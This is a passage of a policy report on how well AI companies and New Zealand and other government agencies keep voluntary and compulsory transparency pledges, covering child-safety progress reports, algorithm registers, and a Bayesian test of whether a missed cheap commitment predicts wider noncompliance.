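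### Child-safety commitments with a promise to report

Two months after Munich, ten AI companies agreed to principles for preventing the use of generative AI to sexually exploit children. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and All Tech Is Human, which works on technology's effects on society, organized the initiative. An eleventh company, Invoke, joined in July 2024.

Many of these principles are hard for outsiders to check. For example, the companies promise to detect and remove child sexual abuse material in their training data, which only they can see. But they also promised to report their progress. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report quarterly, though some agreed only to annual reports. Stability AI said it would report annually, beginning in 2025.

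| Published | Companies that reported |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Civitai, Metaphysic |
| October 2024 | Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic |
| January 2025 | Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic |
| October 2025, covering April 2024 to April 2025 | All eleven: the three above plus Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI |

Every company therefore delivered at least one report. The annual report appeared on October 21, 2025, the date of the announcement in Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025). That was six months after the end of the period it covered, but the companies had no fixed deadline.

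Companies could answer a survey or supply reports they had already published. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) lists five that supplied existing reports: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI. Anthropic and Google also answered the survey. Using an existing report saves work, but it makes companies harder to compare because each one chooses what to cover.

Thorn compared some companies' answers with their promises and published a list of what was still missing, though it did not verify the answers. Its reports are therefore more informative than the election updates, in which companies mostly described their successes. In July 2024 Thorn noted that Civitai, a website where people share AI models, still had to add child-safety information to its model cards. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had already done so. Civitai's item was still outstanding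 in January 2025. It sounds easy to deliver, though Civitai hosts models made by other people and may have needed their help to describe them.

Civitai and Metaphysic kept their promise to report on their progress while other promises stalled. In October 2024, both reported no further progress and cited other priorities, which for Metaphysic included raising money. Metaphysic reported no further progress in January either.

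In the annual report, companies could choose whether Thorn analysed the gaps. The section on training data includes this analysis for Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or Mistral. A year after making the commitment, Anthropic volunteered that it was still setting up a system to match training data against known abuse images. It also said it had not trained or released any models that produce images, video or audio.

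Seven companies signed both this pledge and the election accord: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All seven appear in Thorn's annual report, although Amazon and Stability AI had skipped the accord's September update and Anthropic and Meta had not answered the Brennan Center's email. These companies thus reported more reliably when they had promised to report and an organization was collecting the results. The subject may also have mattered, because few companies would want to be the only one with nothing to report on child abuse.

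The promise to report has since become looser. Thorn (2025) announced a move to annual reports for all companies "who choose to participate". The three companies that had reported every quarter are now due to report only once a year. If participation is optional, a company that skips a year may not be breaking any promise.

### When a company withdraws a principle

On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. It had adopted the list in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the change by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

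Withdrawing a principle is different from breaching it. Showing a breach would require evidence that Google built or sold a prohibited weapon while the exclusion was in force, and the change of text is not evidence of that. A tracker should record the exclusion as "withdrawn", with the date and the company's reasons, and judge Google's conduct, including any weapons contracts, by the principles in force at the time. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause development should also be recorded as "withdrawn".

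Counting a withdrawal as a breach would also give companies a reason to leave abandoned promises on their websites. A company that openly drops a promise at least tells employees and customers that it no longer applies. But a withdrawn promise shouldn't count as delivered either. Google gave up little by ruling out weapons while it had no wish to sell AI for them, and a promise offers little protection if the company can drop it once it becomes inconvenient.

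The new text is also harder to test. Google now promises appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A single contract could have proved a breach of the old text, but a critic would now have to show that Google's oversight of the contract was inadequate, using records that only Google and its customer hold.

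## Government algorithm charters and registers

Government agencies have few competitors, so they should find it easier than Google or OpenAI to publish a list of the algorithms they use. New Zealand provided an early test in July 2020, when its statistics agency, Stats NZ, launched the Algorithm Charter, in which agencies promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions. The ministerial press release on the news website Scoop named 21 signatories, including the Ministry of Justice and the Defence Force. The government's data website, data.govt.nz, now lists 29.

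### What the agencies agreed to do

The charter's easiest items to deliver are describing an algorithm in plain English, making information about its data and processes available, and naming someone to answer the public's questions. Only the contact point is a firm promise; the other two are things that transparency "may include". All three are compulsory only for algorithms that the agency itself rates as high-risk.

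Nobody supervises the signatories. Buddle Findlay's *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, a law firm's history of the charter, gives two reasons. A government stocktake in 2018 had suggested that existing rules already covered many algorithms, and a new overseer would have cost money. Members of the public who commented on the draft worried about accountability. Stats NZ acknowledged that letting agencies decide the scope could help them avoid reasonable scrutiny of harmful algorithms.

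Some heavy users of algorithms never signed New Zealand's algorithm charter. *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (Bocacao, 2026), a master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington, lists the Treasury, the Reserve Bank, the Customs Service and Health New Zealand among the notable non-signatories as of March 2026. A study of the signatories' record therefore leaves out some of the agencies whose algorithms matter most.

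### The first-year review

The charter did set a date for one item, a review after twelve months. Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry, which was due to finish the review by the end of November 2021. Taylor Fry delivered data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021) on December 20, about three weeks late. By then 27 agencies had signed the charter.

Two Taylor Fry consultants carried out 25 interviews, most lasting about an hour. Fifteen were with staff at the fourteen agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms, and ten were with outside experts. The consultants also sent questionnaires to other agencies and read internal and public documents. Stats NZ had excluded the charter's wording and its voluntary status from the review.

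Taylor Fry found "almost universal support" for the charter. This support is less impressive because most signatories also said that the charter placed no significant burden on them. No agency complained that it had stifled innovation, partly because many had barely started to apply it. One expert criticized its vague wording and lack of accountability.

One agency that uses sophisticated algorithms had refused to sign because it feared the work involved. It was probably the Customs Service, the only one of the fourteen agencies interviewed that is not on the list of signatories. Taylor Fry thought the agency might have misread parts of the charter and overestimated the effort.

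The review contains some evidence that the charter changed what agencies published. Some agencies had put lists of their algorithms online, and Taylor Fry believed most of them would not have done so without the charter. This evidence comes largely from the agencies themselves, but the studies of company pledges contain little like it.

Even so, the review described public reporting overall as "fragmented and incomplete". Some agencies were only beginning to list their algorithms, and others had picked only a few examples. Taylor Fry didn't count how many agencies had published a list or named a contact point, so there is no baseline for measuring later progress on the easiest items.

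Some agencies said they had hundreds of processes and struggled to decide which ones counted as algorithms. Agencies also said that staff found it hard to rewrite technical documents in plain English. Others worried that describing an algorithm for detecting crime would make it less effective. As with companies' security programs, this concern justifies withholding the details but seldom justifies concealing that the algorithm exists.

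Agencies rated the risk of their own algorithms. Some told Taylor Fry that the risk matrix was too easy to "game", and some thought another agency had underestimated the risk of a key algorithm.

Taylor Fry recommended an annually updated register of the algorithms covered by the charter. It rated this 4 out of 5 for importance but only 2 for ease, a measure of both the effort required and how clear the solution was. It rated creating an oversight body 1 for ease.

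### What had happened by 2026

Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, later traced what the government had done about the review. They use this to support their main proposal, a New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual (NZAIM) that would replace several overlapping guides. The paper is a university whitepaper, not an official audit. Johniel Bocacao, the lead author, was a master's student who also worked for the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), one of the signatories. Stats NZ staff gave feedback, but Bocacao and colleagues note that the Government Chief Digital Officer, who coordinates agencies' use of AI, was unavailable for comment.

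They sorted the review's practical recommendations into seven groups and gave each a status as of January 2025.

| Recommendation | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools and guidance for assessing risk | Done | The government released a toolkit in December 2023 |
| A forum where agencies share experience | Done | It meets quarterly, with no public updates since September 2023 |
| Guidance on working with Māori | In progress | A Māori data organization, Te Kāhui Raraunga, independently developed a model for governing AI |
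| Technical help with bias and human oversight | In progress | A guide exists for traditional machine learning but not for generative AI |
| New ways to involve the public | No visible progress | The government shelved a report on the subject and dissolved the council responsible |
| An oversight body | No visible progress | An AI advisory panel exists but has no oversight powers |
| An algorithm register, updated annually | No visible progress | The government has promised a central AI register by 2027 |

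The two completed recommendations help agencies do their own work. The three without visible progress would have given the public a say or a way to check on agencies. No agency broke the charter by leaving them undone, because a consultant had suggested them to the government and the signatories had not promised them.

In December 2025, Bocacao and colleagues searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found only one agency-wide stocktake, by the Ministry of Justice. They also found that no agency had published an algorithm impact assessment, a structured account of the harm a system might do and how the agency will prevent it. Agencies that had introduced AI tools had assessed only the effects on privacy.

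#### The Ministry of Justice's page

The Ministry of Justice's *The Algorithm Charter* shows how little an agency needs to write. It covers three algorithms, all used to collect fines and other debts. One sorts staff tasks by priority, and another lists people whose debts the ministry could collect by ordering deductions from their wages or benefits. The third matches debtors with contact details held by the tax department, the social development ministry and a credit reporting agency.

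For each algorithm, the ministry answers the same short questions in plain language: why it uses the algorithm, what information goes in, what comes out, who uses the result and how risky the ministry considers it. The page also gives an email address for further information, so it covers all three of the charter's low-effort items.

But it may not be complete. All three algorithms belong to a single business unit, and none uses machine learning. A reader can't tell whether the rest of the ministry has no operational algorithms or has not listed them.

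#### What a website search can miss

Searching for "algorithm" is a quick and repeatable test, but an agency that publishes the same information under another name could fail it. NZ Police publish a "Technology Capabilities List" on a page that doesn't mention algorithms. In reply to an information request, they referred to the October 2025 edition as a list of the AI, facial recognition and video analytics they were using or testing. They say it covers "significant public facing" technologies and some others, so it is incomplete but still useful.

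The police had previously published more than this. NZ Police (2021) announced that they had commissioned Taylor Fry to list the algorithms they were using or developing. The list was on their website by the time of the charter review, and in that review Taylor Fry cited its own earlier work as an example of good practice. The later search may not have counted the list because consultants had compiled it, or because it was out of date or no longer online.

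A search of agencies' websites can also miss scanned documents, old pages and anything published elsewhere, such as on the code-sharing site GitHub. For these reasons, one stocktake in 29 is best treated as a minimum. The figure doesn't show that publication has declined since 2021, because an agency might still have a list of selected algorithms that doesn't qualify as agency-wide.

A better check would start with a list of algorithms known to be in use. data.govt.nz's stocktake, *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), has an appendix in which participating agencies describe their operational algorithms. A researcher could look for a current public explanation of each algorithm and ask the agency about any explanations they couldn't find. This would take longer but would show whether the information was absent or just hard to find.

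### The agencies' defence

Agencies disclose more when someone asks. Bocacao and colleagues found that agencies often release assessments of algorithms and AI in response to requests under the Official Information Act 1982. The Act lets people request the internal rules an agency uses to make decisions affecting them, and the reasons for a particular decision. ACC put documents about the charter on its website after one request under the Act.

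A legal right to information is stronger than a voluntary promise to publish it, but people can use the right only if they know about it and, often, about the algorithm. Someone whose benefit has been cut may not know that an algorithm was involved. Each request also takes staff time that an agency could save by publishing a simple list in advance.

Agencies also have a reasonable defence for not publishing impact assessments, as they never specifically promised to. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) is part of the optional December 2023 toolkit. According to Buddle Findlay, an agency first answers screening questions about a proposed algorithm and, if the answers suggest high risk, completes a full assessment with 40 open-ended questions, supported by a guide of almost 80 pages. That is too much work to count as a low-effort item, though publishing an existing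 assessment would take little work.

The lack of simple lists is harder to excuse, since agencies can evidently describe their systems when a central office sends them a form. In the New Zealand Government's *2026 cross-agency AI survey* (2026), 59 organizations reported 545 uses of AI, up from 272 reported by 70 organizations the year before. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* attributes 432 of the 545 to public service organizations and the rest to the wider public sector.

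Some uses in the survey fall outside the charter, since only 31% were operational and many may be low-risk office tools. The charter also covers older kinds of algorithm that agencies may not regard as AI. Still, the survey weakens the argument that agencies would have to start from scratch.

Bocacao and colleagues believe that the government could create a basic register on data.govt.nz "with little additional work", because agencies already know how to upload material and the site would only need a tag for algorithms. Taylor Fry's low score for ease seems to conflict with this, but in 2021 many agencies still had to find out which algorithms they had. They have since answered several central surveys, so a basic list would probably take little work now, though keeping it accurate every year would take more.

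Signing the charter also doesn't commit an agency to having its own AI policy. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reported in December that the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, a signatory, had stopped work on one in March. Also in March, the ministry received a recommendation to expand AI "across all common processes" and first tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to the public. Staff had raised concerns about governance and risk assessments when the ministry consulted them, but the ministry didn't tell them it had abandoned the policy.

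The ministry had switched to treating AI as business as usual, which might be reasonable if its existing rules were good enough. But it had also published guidance on responsible AI for businesses in July 2025, so it almost certainly thought the subject needed some special attention.

### Deadlines set with an outside body

New Zealand also made promises about the charter through the Open Government Partnership, whose member governments agree to action plans and accept independent reviews of them. *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use (NZ0031)* covers the commitment for 2022 to 2024. The reviewers called the commitment verifiable but rated its ambition "low" and its early results "moderate". The published record has no rating for completion.

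These promises had dates, unlike most of the charter's items. The next table compares them with the first-year review and the planned register.

| Item | Due | Delivered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the charter | Before the end of November 2021 | December 20, 2021 | Date on the review |
| Forum for signatories | June 2023 | Running by September 2023 | Last public update, according to Bocacao and colleagues |
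| Plan for the most important recommendations | December 2023 | Date unclear | Buddle Findlay describes a plan in three phases |
| Tools, guidance and other support | December 2024 | Toolkit in December 2023 | Date on the user guide |
| Central store of AI registries | 2027 | Not yet due | Government work programme |

The government did reasonably well on the dated items, although "tools, guidance and other supports" is so broad that almost any new document would count. It had planned to start work on that item in June 2024, six months after the toolkit came out, so it may have intended something beyond the toolkit. All three promises in the action plan were about helping agencies, and none required an agency to tell the public anything. The government could therefore carry out the whole plan without any new algorithm appearing online.

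The wording of the promised register has a similar weakness. Bocacao and colleagues describe it as a central AI register due by 2027. The New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI work programme* instead lists a hub for "the efficient sharing of AI resources by agencies", which will include registries, standards and tools. The entry for the hub has no date of its own, and the 2027 date comes from the title of the government's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*. Neither document promises that the public will be able to see the registries, so the government could deliver the hub on time and leave citizens no better informed.

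### Compulsory publication in three other countries

Canada, Britain and the United States have gone further by requiring government bodies to publish information about their algorithmic systems. Their experience suggests that such requirements help but aren't enough on their own.

#### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is compulsory for federal departments that use automation in decisions about people, and has applied to new systems since April 2020. Before putting a system into use, a department must complete a questionnaire that scores the system's likely impact and publish the assessment on a central government website.

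The score determines what else the department must do. Bocacao explains that systems at the lowest of four levels need no expert review, those at the middle two need at least one reviewer, and those at the highest need two. New Zealand's signatories promise "regularly peer reviewing algorithms" without specifying how many reviewers or how often. The Canadian requirement is therefore stricter for dangerous systems and less demanding for harmless ones. Canada has also reviewed its directive four times, while New Zealand has had one formal review of its charter.

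Even so, the number of published assessments stayed small. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, released a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tested. At the time, the official website had fewer than twenty assessments. The gap overstates noncompliance, because the directive doesn't cover every tool and excludes most systems that predate it.

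In November 2025 the Canadian government launched a broader register with about 400 AI systems from 42 institutions. It compiled the first version centrally, largely from information that departments had already recorded or disclosed elsewhere. Bocacao and colleagues propose something similar for New Zealand.

#### The United Kingdom

In November 2021 the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a voluntary template for public bodies to describe a tool, its purpose, its data and its risks. In February 2024 it announced that central government departments would have to use the standard.

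The Guardian reported in late November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement was announced, and that the whole public sector had only nine records. The government published another fourteen in mid-December. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which considered this too few.

Departments are unlikely to have written and approved fourteen records in three weeks, so they were probably already working on them when the article appeared. The publicity may have sped up the final approvals, but most of the records appeared only after a template had been available for three years and a requirement had been in place for nine months.

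#### The United States

In December 2020 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year and make the lists public, with exceptions for sensitive information. The order did not apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Congress put a similar requirement into law two years later.

In the best early check, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) of Stanford University examined how well the government had carried out two executive orders and a law on AI. Using public information, they could confirm that the government had met fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. They also looked for the required lists at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

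Like the White House scores for companies, these results depend on what was public. But here agencies had a duty to publish, so an agency that drew up a list and kept it private still failed to deliver. An agency with no AI had a better reason for publishing nothing, though it could have published a short statement that it had none.

In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the lists of AI uses at 23 large agencies. Twenty of the agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but fifteen of their lists had missing or inaccurate information. A year later, a combined government inventory included more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies.

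The counts from all four countries are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Country | Item | Duty | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Explain how algorithms inform decisions | Voluntary since 2020 | Reporting "fragmented and incomplete", 2021 | One agency-wide stocktake among 29 signatories, December 2025 |
| Canada | Publish an impact assessment before using a system | Compulsory for new systems since 2020 | Fewer than 20 assessments, April 2024 | About 400 systems on a separate register, November 2025 |
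| United Kingdom | Publish a standard record for each tool | Voluntary from 2021, required of departments from 2024 | 9 records, November 2024 | 33 records, January 2025 |
| United States | Publish an annual list of AI uses | Compulsory since 2020 | Nearly half of agencies had no list, 2023 study | More than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies, December 2024 |

A rising total doesn't prove that compliance has improved. New Zealand's survey count doubled in a year, largely because agencies were using more AI. To measure compliance, an auditor needs to know how many systems an agency should have listed, and outsiders rarely have that number. The Stanford study avoided part of this problem by counting agencies instead of systems.

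### What got agencies to publish

A legal duty made some difference, because American agencies that would never have volunteered a list had to produce one, but compliance was slow. British departments ignored their requirement for months, and the Stanford researchers found widespread noncompliance more than a year after the American order. Agencies faced no fines for missing any of these requirements, so officials could treat them much like voluntary pledges.

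Templates alone did even less. Britain's template produced a handful of records in three years, and New Zealand's toolkit had produced no published assessments after two years. A template saves work for an agency that has already decided to publish and makes the results easier to compare, but it gives a reluctant agency no reason to publish.

Outside pressure worked better in at least one case. In 2020 it emerged that New Zealand's police commissioner had not known that officers had tried Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition product. The Spinoff's *The trialling of new tech by NZ Police leaves more questions* reports that police then urgently commissioned a review, which found twenty technologies tested or in use and nine more under consideration.

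A reporter obtained the results through an information request. According to RNZ (2020), police asked him to delete the document because an official had released it without the proper approvals, and he refused. Police said they still intended to put it on their website, and by July 2021 they had published the first edition of their regular list. They had signed the charter in the meantime, so we can't attribute the list to the scandal alone. This kind of pressure also affects only the agencies that reporters happen to look into.

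Results were most consistent when a central office asked every agency for the same information by a set date and published the answers itself. New Zealand did something similar in 2018, two years before the charter, and published a report with descriptions from the participating agencies. Its annual AI surveys get answers from dozens of organizations. The American inventory and Canada's new register also rely on central collection. This gives agencies a specific request to answer rather than a vague duty to be open, and the central office can see which ones haven't replied.

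Four countries are too few to separate the effects of a duty to publish, a deadline and a central body that collects the lists, because these are often introduced together. New Zealand could test them with little extra work, since it already has the survey and the website. If it published each agency's answers by name and noted which signatories had not replied, it could find out how many lists are missing because of the work involved and how many because nobody asked for them.

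## Does a missed cheap item predict wider noncompliance?

If an agency hasn't published a list of its algorithms, it may be ignoring the whole charter, or its staff may just be waiting for someone to ask. A company's missing safety framework or model card is equally ambiguous. Outsiders can't check most of the hard items in a pledge, so they would like to use the missing document to judge how the signatory treats the rest.

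### What a miss could mean

When a signatory doesn't deliver an item that costs almost nothing, the miss may be a warning about the rest of its pledge, because expense can't explain it. One possible explanation is that the people in charge made little effort because they didn't care much about the pledge. Another is weak internal control, where they meant to keep the pledge but nobody kept track of what it contained.

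Indifference and weak internal control both suggest that a signatory will miss other items too. A signatory that doesn't care will neglect the items nobody can see and deliver the ones that bring good publicity, while one with weak control will miss items more or less at random, including some it would have been happy to deliver. Either explanation would fit xAI's late framework and late model card in 2025.

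A signatory can also miss a cheap item for fairly innocent reasons. It may disagree about what the pledge covers, as OpenAI did when it published no report for GPT-4.1. It may not have assigned the item to anyone. For example, some companies may have left AI out of their bug bounties because the staff who ran the programs had never read the pledge. Its business may have changed, as Inflection's did. Or it may have done the work but kept it confidential for security reasons.

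An outsider usually can't tell which cause applies in a given case, but they can work out how strongly a miss suggests wider noncompliance if they know how often serious and unserious signatories miss the same item.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The percentages in this example are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works.

Suppose that 100 organizations sign a pledge and 40 of them aren't serious, meaning that they will make little effort to keep the rest of it. A clear, cheap item falls due. Serious signatories deliver it 95% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Twenty of the 40 unserious signatories therefore miss the item, and so do three of the 60 serious ones. Of the 23 that missed it, 20 aren't serious, or 87%. As a formula:

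0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.87

A miss raises the probability that a signatory isn't serious from 40% to 87%. A delivery lowers it only to 26%, because 20 of the 77 signatories that deliver the item aren't serious.

Missing the item is stronger evidence about a signatory's seriousness than delivering it, because unserious signatories often deliver something this easy. They miss it ten times as often as serious ones (50% against 5%), while serious signatories deliver it less than twice as often as unserious ones (95% against 50%).

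Vague wording removes most of this advantage. If only 70% of serious signatories deliver the item, because the rest read it differently or think it doesn't apply to them, then 18 serious signatories miss it along with the 20 others. A miss then raises the probability only to 53%.

An item is also poor evidence if everyone has a selfish reason to deliver it, as companies have for describing what their models can do. The last row of the table assumes that 90% of unserious signatories deliver such an item.

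| Kind of cheap item | Serious signatories that deliver | Others that deliver | Probability of "not serious" after a miss | After a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 50% | 87% | 26% |
| Vague | 70% | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Clear, and good for business | 95% | 90% | 57% | 39% |

A missed item also predicts little when almost nobody delivers it. Only one of New Zealand's 29 signatories had an agency-wide list of algorithms, so lacking one hardly distinguishes an agency from the rest.

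The result also depends on the starting estimate. If an organization has a good record and the chance that it isn't serious is only 10%, missing a clear item raises that chance to 53%, not 87%. One late model card is therefore much less reason to worry if the company is normally punctual than if people know nothing about it.

Several misses are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. In the example, two independent misses would raise the probability of wider noncompliance from 40% to 98.5%. If both items belonged in the same missing document, the second miss would add almost no evidence, and the probability would stay at about 87%, as it was after one miss.

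A reminder can help show whether a signatory overlooked an item or didn't want to deliver it. Suppose 80% of serious signatories deliver within a month of a reminder, compared with 30% of the others. If a signatory still hasn't delivered by then, the probability that it is unserious rises from 87% to 96%. If it has delivered, the probability falls to 71%. On this reasoning, xAI's behaviour after May 2025 was stronger evidence of how serious it was than the deadline it missed that month. The company took another three months to deliver, even though the Midas Project and several news sites had reported the failure.

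Cheap items will probably become worse evidence as more people track them. A company that knows trackers check for a framework can write one to avoid bad publicity, even if it has no interest in the rest of the pledge. The item then moves towards the bottom row of the table.

### Testing the idea on the White House scores

Wang and colleagues released all 480 of their White House scores, so anyone can check whether companies that missed easy items also did worse on the rest. A fair test requires choosing the easy items by how little effort they take, without looking at the results, and leaving them out of the score being predicted.

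Eight of the thirty indicators fit the definition of a cheap item. Companies all scored the same on three of them, because every company reported its model's capabilities and joined a forum, and none received the point for helping citizens understand AI. The other five cover reporting limitations, reporting appropriate uses, reporting inappropriate uses, and the two routes to a bug bounty. The test combines the two bug bounty indicators, which leaves four usable items.

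The outcome is each company's score on the remaining indicators, excluding the four on watermarking, for which eight companies received the points automatically. That leaves eighteen indicators, on subjects such as safety testing, information sharing, security and research. Palantir's outcome covers only fifteen because it also received the three points on model weights automatically.

| Company | Cheap items missed | Score on the other indicators |
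|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limitations, appropriate uses | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Anthropic | None | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Google | None | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Microsoft | None | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Amazon | None | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Meta | None | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| IBM | Bug bounty | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Nvidia | Bug bounty | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Salesforce | Bug bounty | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Cohere | Bug bounty | 4 of 18 (22%) |
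| Palantir | Limitations, bug bounty | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Scale AI | Limitations, bug bounty | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Stability AI | Bug bounty | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Adobe | Appropriate uses | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Apple | All four | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Inflection | Appropriate uses | 2 of 18 (11%) |

These figures come from the company-by-company appendix. A chart in the same paper shows one more point for Scale AI, which would raise its score to 22%.

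Missing an item at first appears to predict wider noncompliance. The five companies that missed none averaged 63% on the other indicators, while the eleven that missed at least one averaged 28%. Ten of those eleven scored below 40%.

The exception is OpenAI, which missed two cheap items but got the highest score of all. It missed one of them because the scorers decided that its system card for o1 described several safety challenges but not the model's limitations as a whole. Google passed the same item with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supported. A different pair of scorers could easily have passed OpenAI or failed Google and Cohere.

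Taking the items one at a time makes the pattern look weaker.

| Cheap item | Companies that missed it | Their average on the other indicators | Average of the companies that delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report inappropriate uses | 1 | 11% | 41% |
| Report appropriate uses | 4 | 31% | 41% |
| Report limitations | 4 | 34% | 40% |
| Include AI in a bug bounty | 8 | 24% | 53% |

The first row depends entirely on Apple. The gaps in the next two rows are small only because OpenAI is among the companies that missed those items. Without OpenAI, the average for the companies that missed falls to 11% for appropriate uses and 16% for limitations.

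The bug bounty row splits the companies most evenly and shows a large gap, but membership of the Frontier Model Forum explains the gap. All six forum members had a bounty. Among the other ten companies, the two with a bounty, Adobe and Inflection, averaged 11% on the remaining indicators, lower than the 24% average for the eight without one.

The same problem affects the comparison between companies with no misses and all the others. Every company without a miss belongs to the forum, and OpenAI is the only forum member with misses. The data therefore can't separate the effect of careful compliance from whatever else forum members have in common, such as money, staff and a business that suits the pledge.

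#### How much sixteen companies can show

Across the sixteen companies, the correlation between the number of cheap items delivered and the score on the rest is 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. Removing OpenAI alone raises the correlation to 0.73. Because the result depends so much on one company, a missed cheap item isn't a sound basis for predicting how another company will do on the rest.

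The scores also give a rough check on the percentages in the worked example. If a "serious" company is one that scored more than half on the other indicators, six of the 16 qualify. One of those six failed to report limitations, as did three of the other ten, so misses were 1.8 times as common among the weaker companies. In the example, the ratio was ten for a clear item and 1.7 for a vague one. On this evidence, reporting limitations behaves like a vague item, as expected given what Google and Cohere could pass with.

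The biggest weakness is that a company's openness affects both sides of the comparison, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Silence counts as a miss, so a company with a large communications department will score points on both the easy items and the harder ones, even if its conduct is no better than anyone else's. Excluding the three remaining public-reporting indicators from the outcome barely changes the result (64% for companies with no misses, 28% for the rest), but the other fifteen also depend on published evidence. The test can therefore show that companies which publish one thing tend to publish others, but not that a company with no limitations section is careless with its model weights.

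Using a cheap item from a different pledge, checked by someone else, avoids part of this problem. Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and METR recorded which of them published a safety framework. The eight that did so by March 2025 averaged 58% on the White House outcome. The other two, IBM, which delivered in form only, and Inflection, which published nothing, averaged 25%. The argument predicts a gap in this direction, but the lower average covers only two companies, and IBM scored higher than Nvidia and Cohere, which both published frameworks.

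### What the Future of Life Institute's index adds

The Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute covers fewer companies than the White House study but uses a wider range of evidence. It includes nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. It also surveyed all nine companies, and five responded.

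The table adds each company's record on the Seoul framework. Numbers in brackets are the index's scores, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Seoul framework | Answered the survey | Overall grade | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On time | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | On time | Yes | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | On time | Yes | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | On time | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D- |
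| Zhipu AI | Not delivered | Yes | D- (0.88) | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | D- (0.87) | C- |
| xAI | Late | No | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | F (0.47) | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not delivered | No | F (0.33) | F |

Three of the four companies that ignored the survey failed overall. The five that answered averaged 1.83, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. No pledge included answering the survey, so the four didn't break a promise by ignoring it, but every company received the request, and answering took fairly little effort.

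Part of the gap is automatic, because responding to the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers had weighted everything equally, that indicator could have moved a company's overall score by no more than about 0.07. The indirect effect of not responding is probably larger. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used the survey to describe whistleblowing arrangements that the public couldn't otherwise see, and companies that didn't respond missed that chance. The institute acknowledges that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

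The grades for current harms are a better outcome to test, because this domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of its nine indicators are results on outside safety benchmarks, which a company can't improve by filling in a survey. Others cover real incidents and how companies responded.

The gap is just as large for current harms. With letter grades converted to numbers, companies that answered the survey averaged 1.82, and those that didn't averaged 0.60. Among the seven Seoul signatories, the four that published on time averaged 1.85, and the three that published late or not at all averaged 0.57.

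This is the best evidence so far that delivering the cheap items is related to something besides openness, but it is thin because xAI and Mistral account for most of both gaps. xAI's F reflects reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. Those are serious failures of conduct, and xAI had also been late with its framework and model card.

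Meta and Zhipu are counterexamples. Meta published its framework on time and answered the survey, but reviewers marked it down over child safety, citing a jury finding that cost it $375 million. Zhipu has never published a framework, yet its grade for current harms was a full letter higher than Meta's.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-source efforts. Businesses that download its open-weight models can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one that measures whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. That is very hard for any company that releases the weights. But Alibaba and Zhipu also release open-weight models and each got a C- for current harms, so openness doesn't fully explain Mistral's F. It also doesn't explain the missing framework, because Mistral could write one no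 matter what kind of model it releases.

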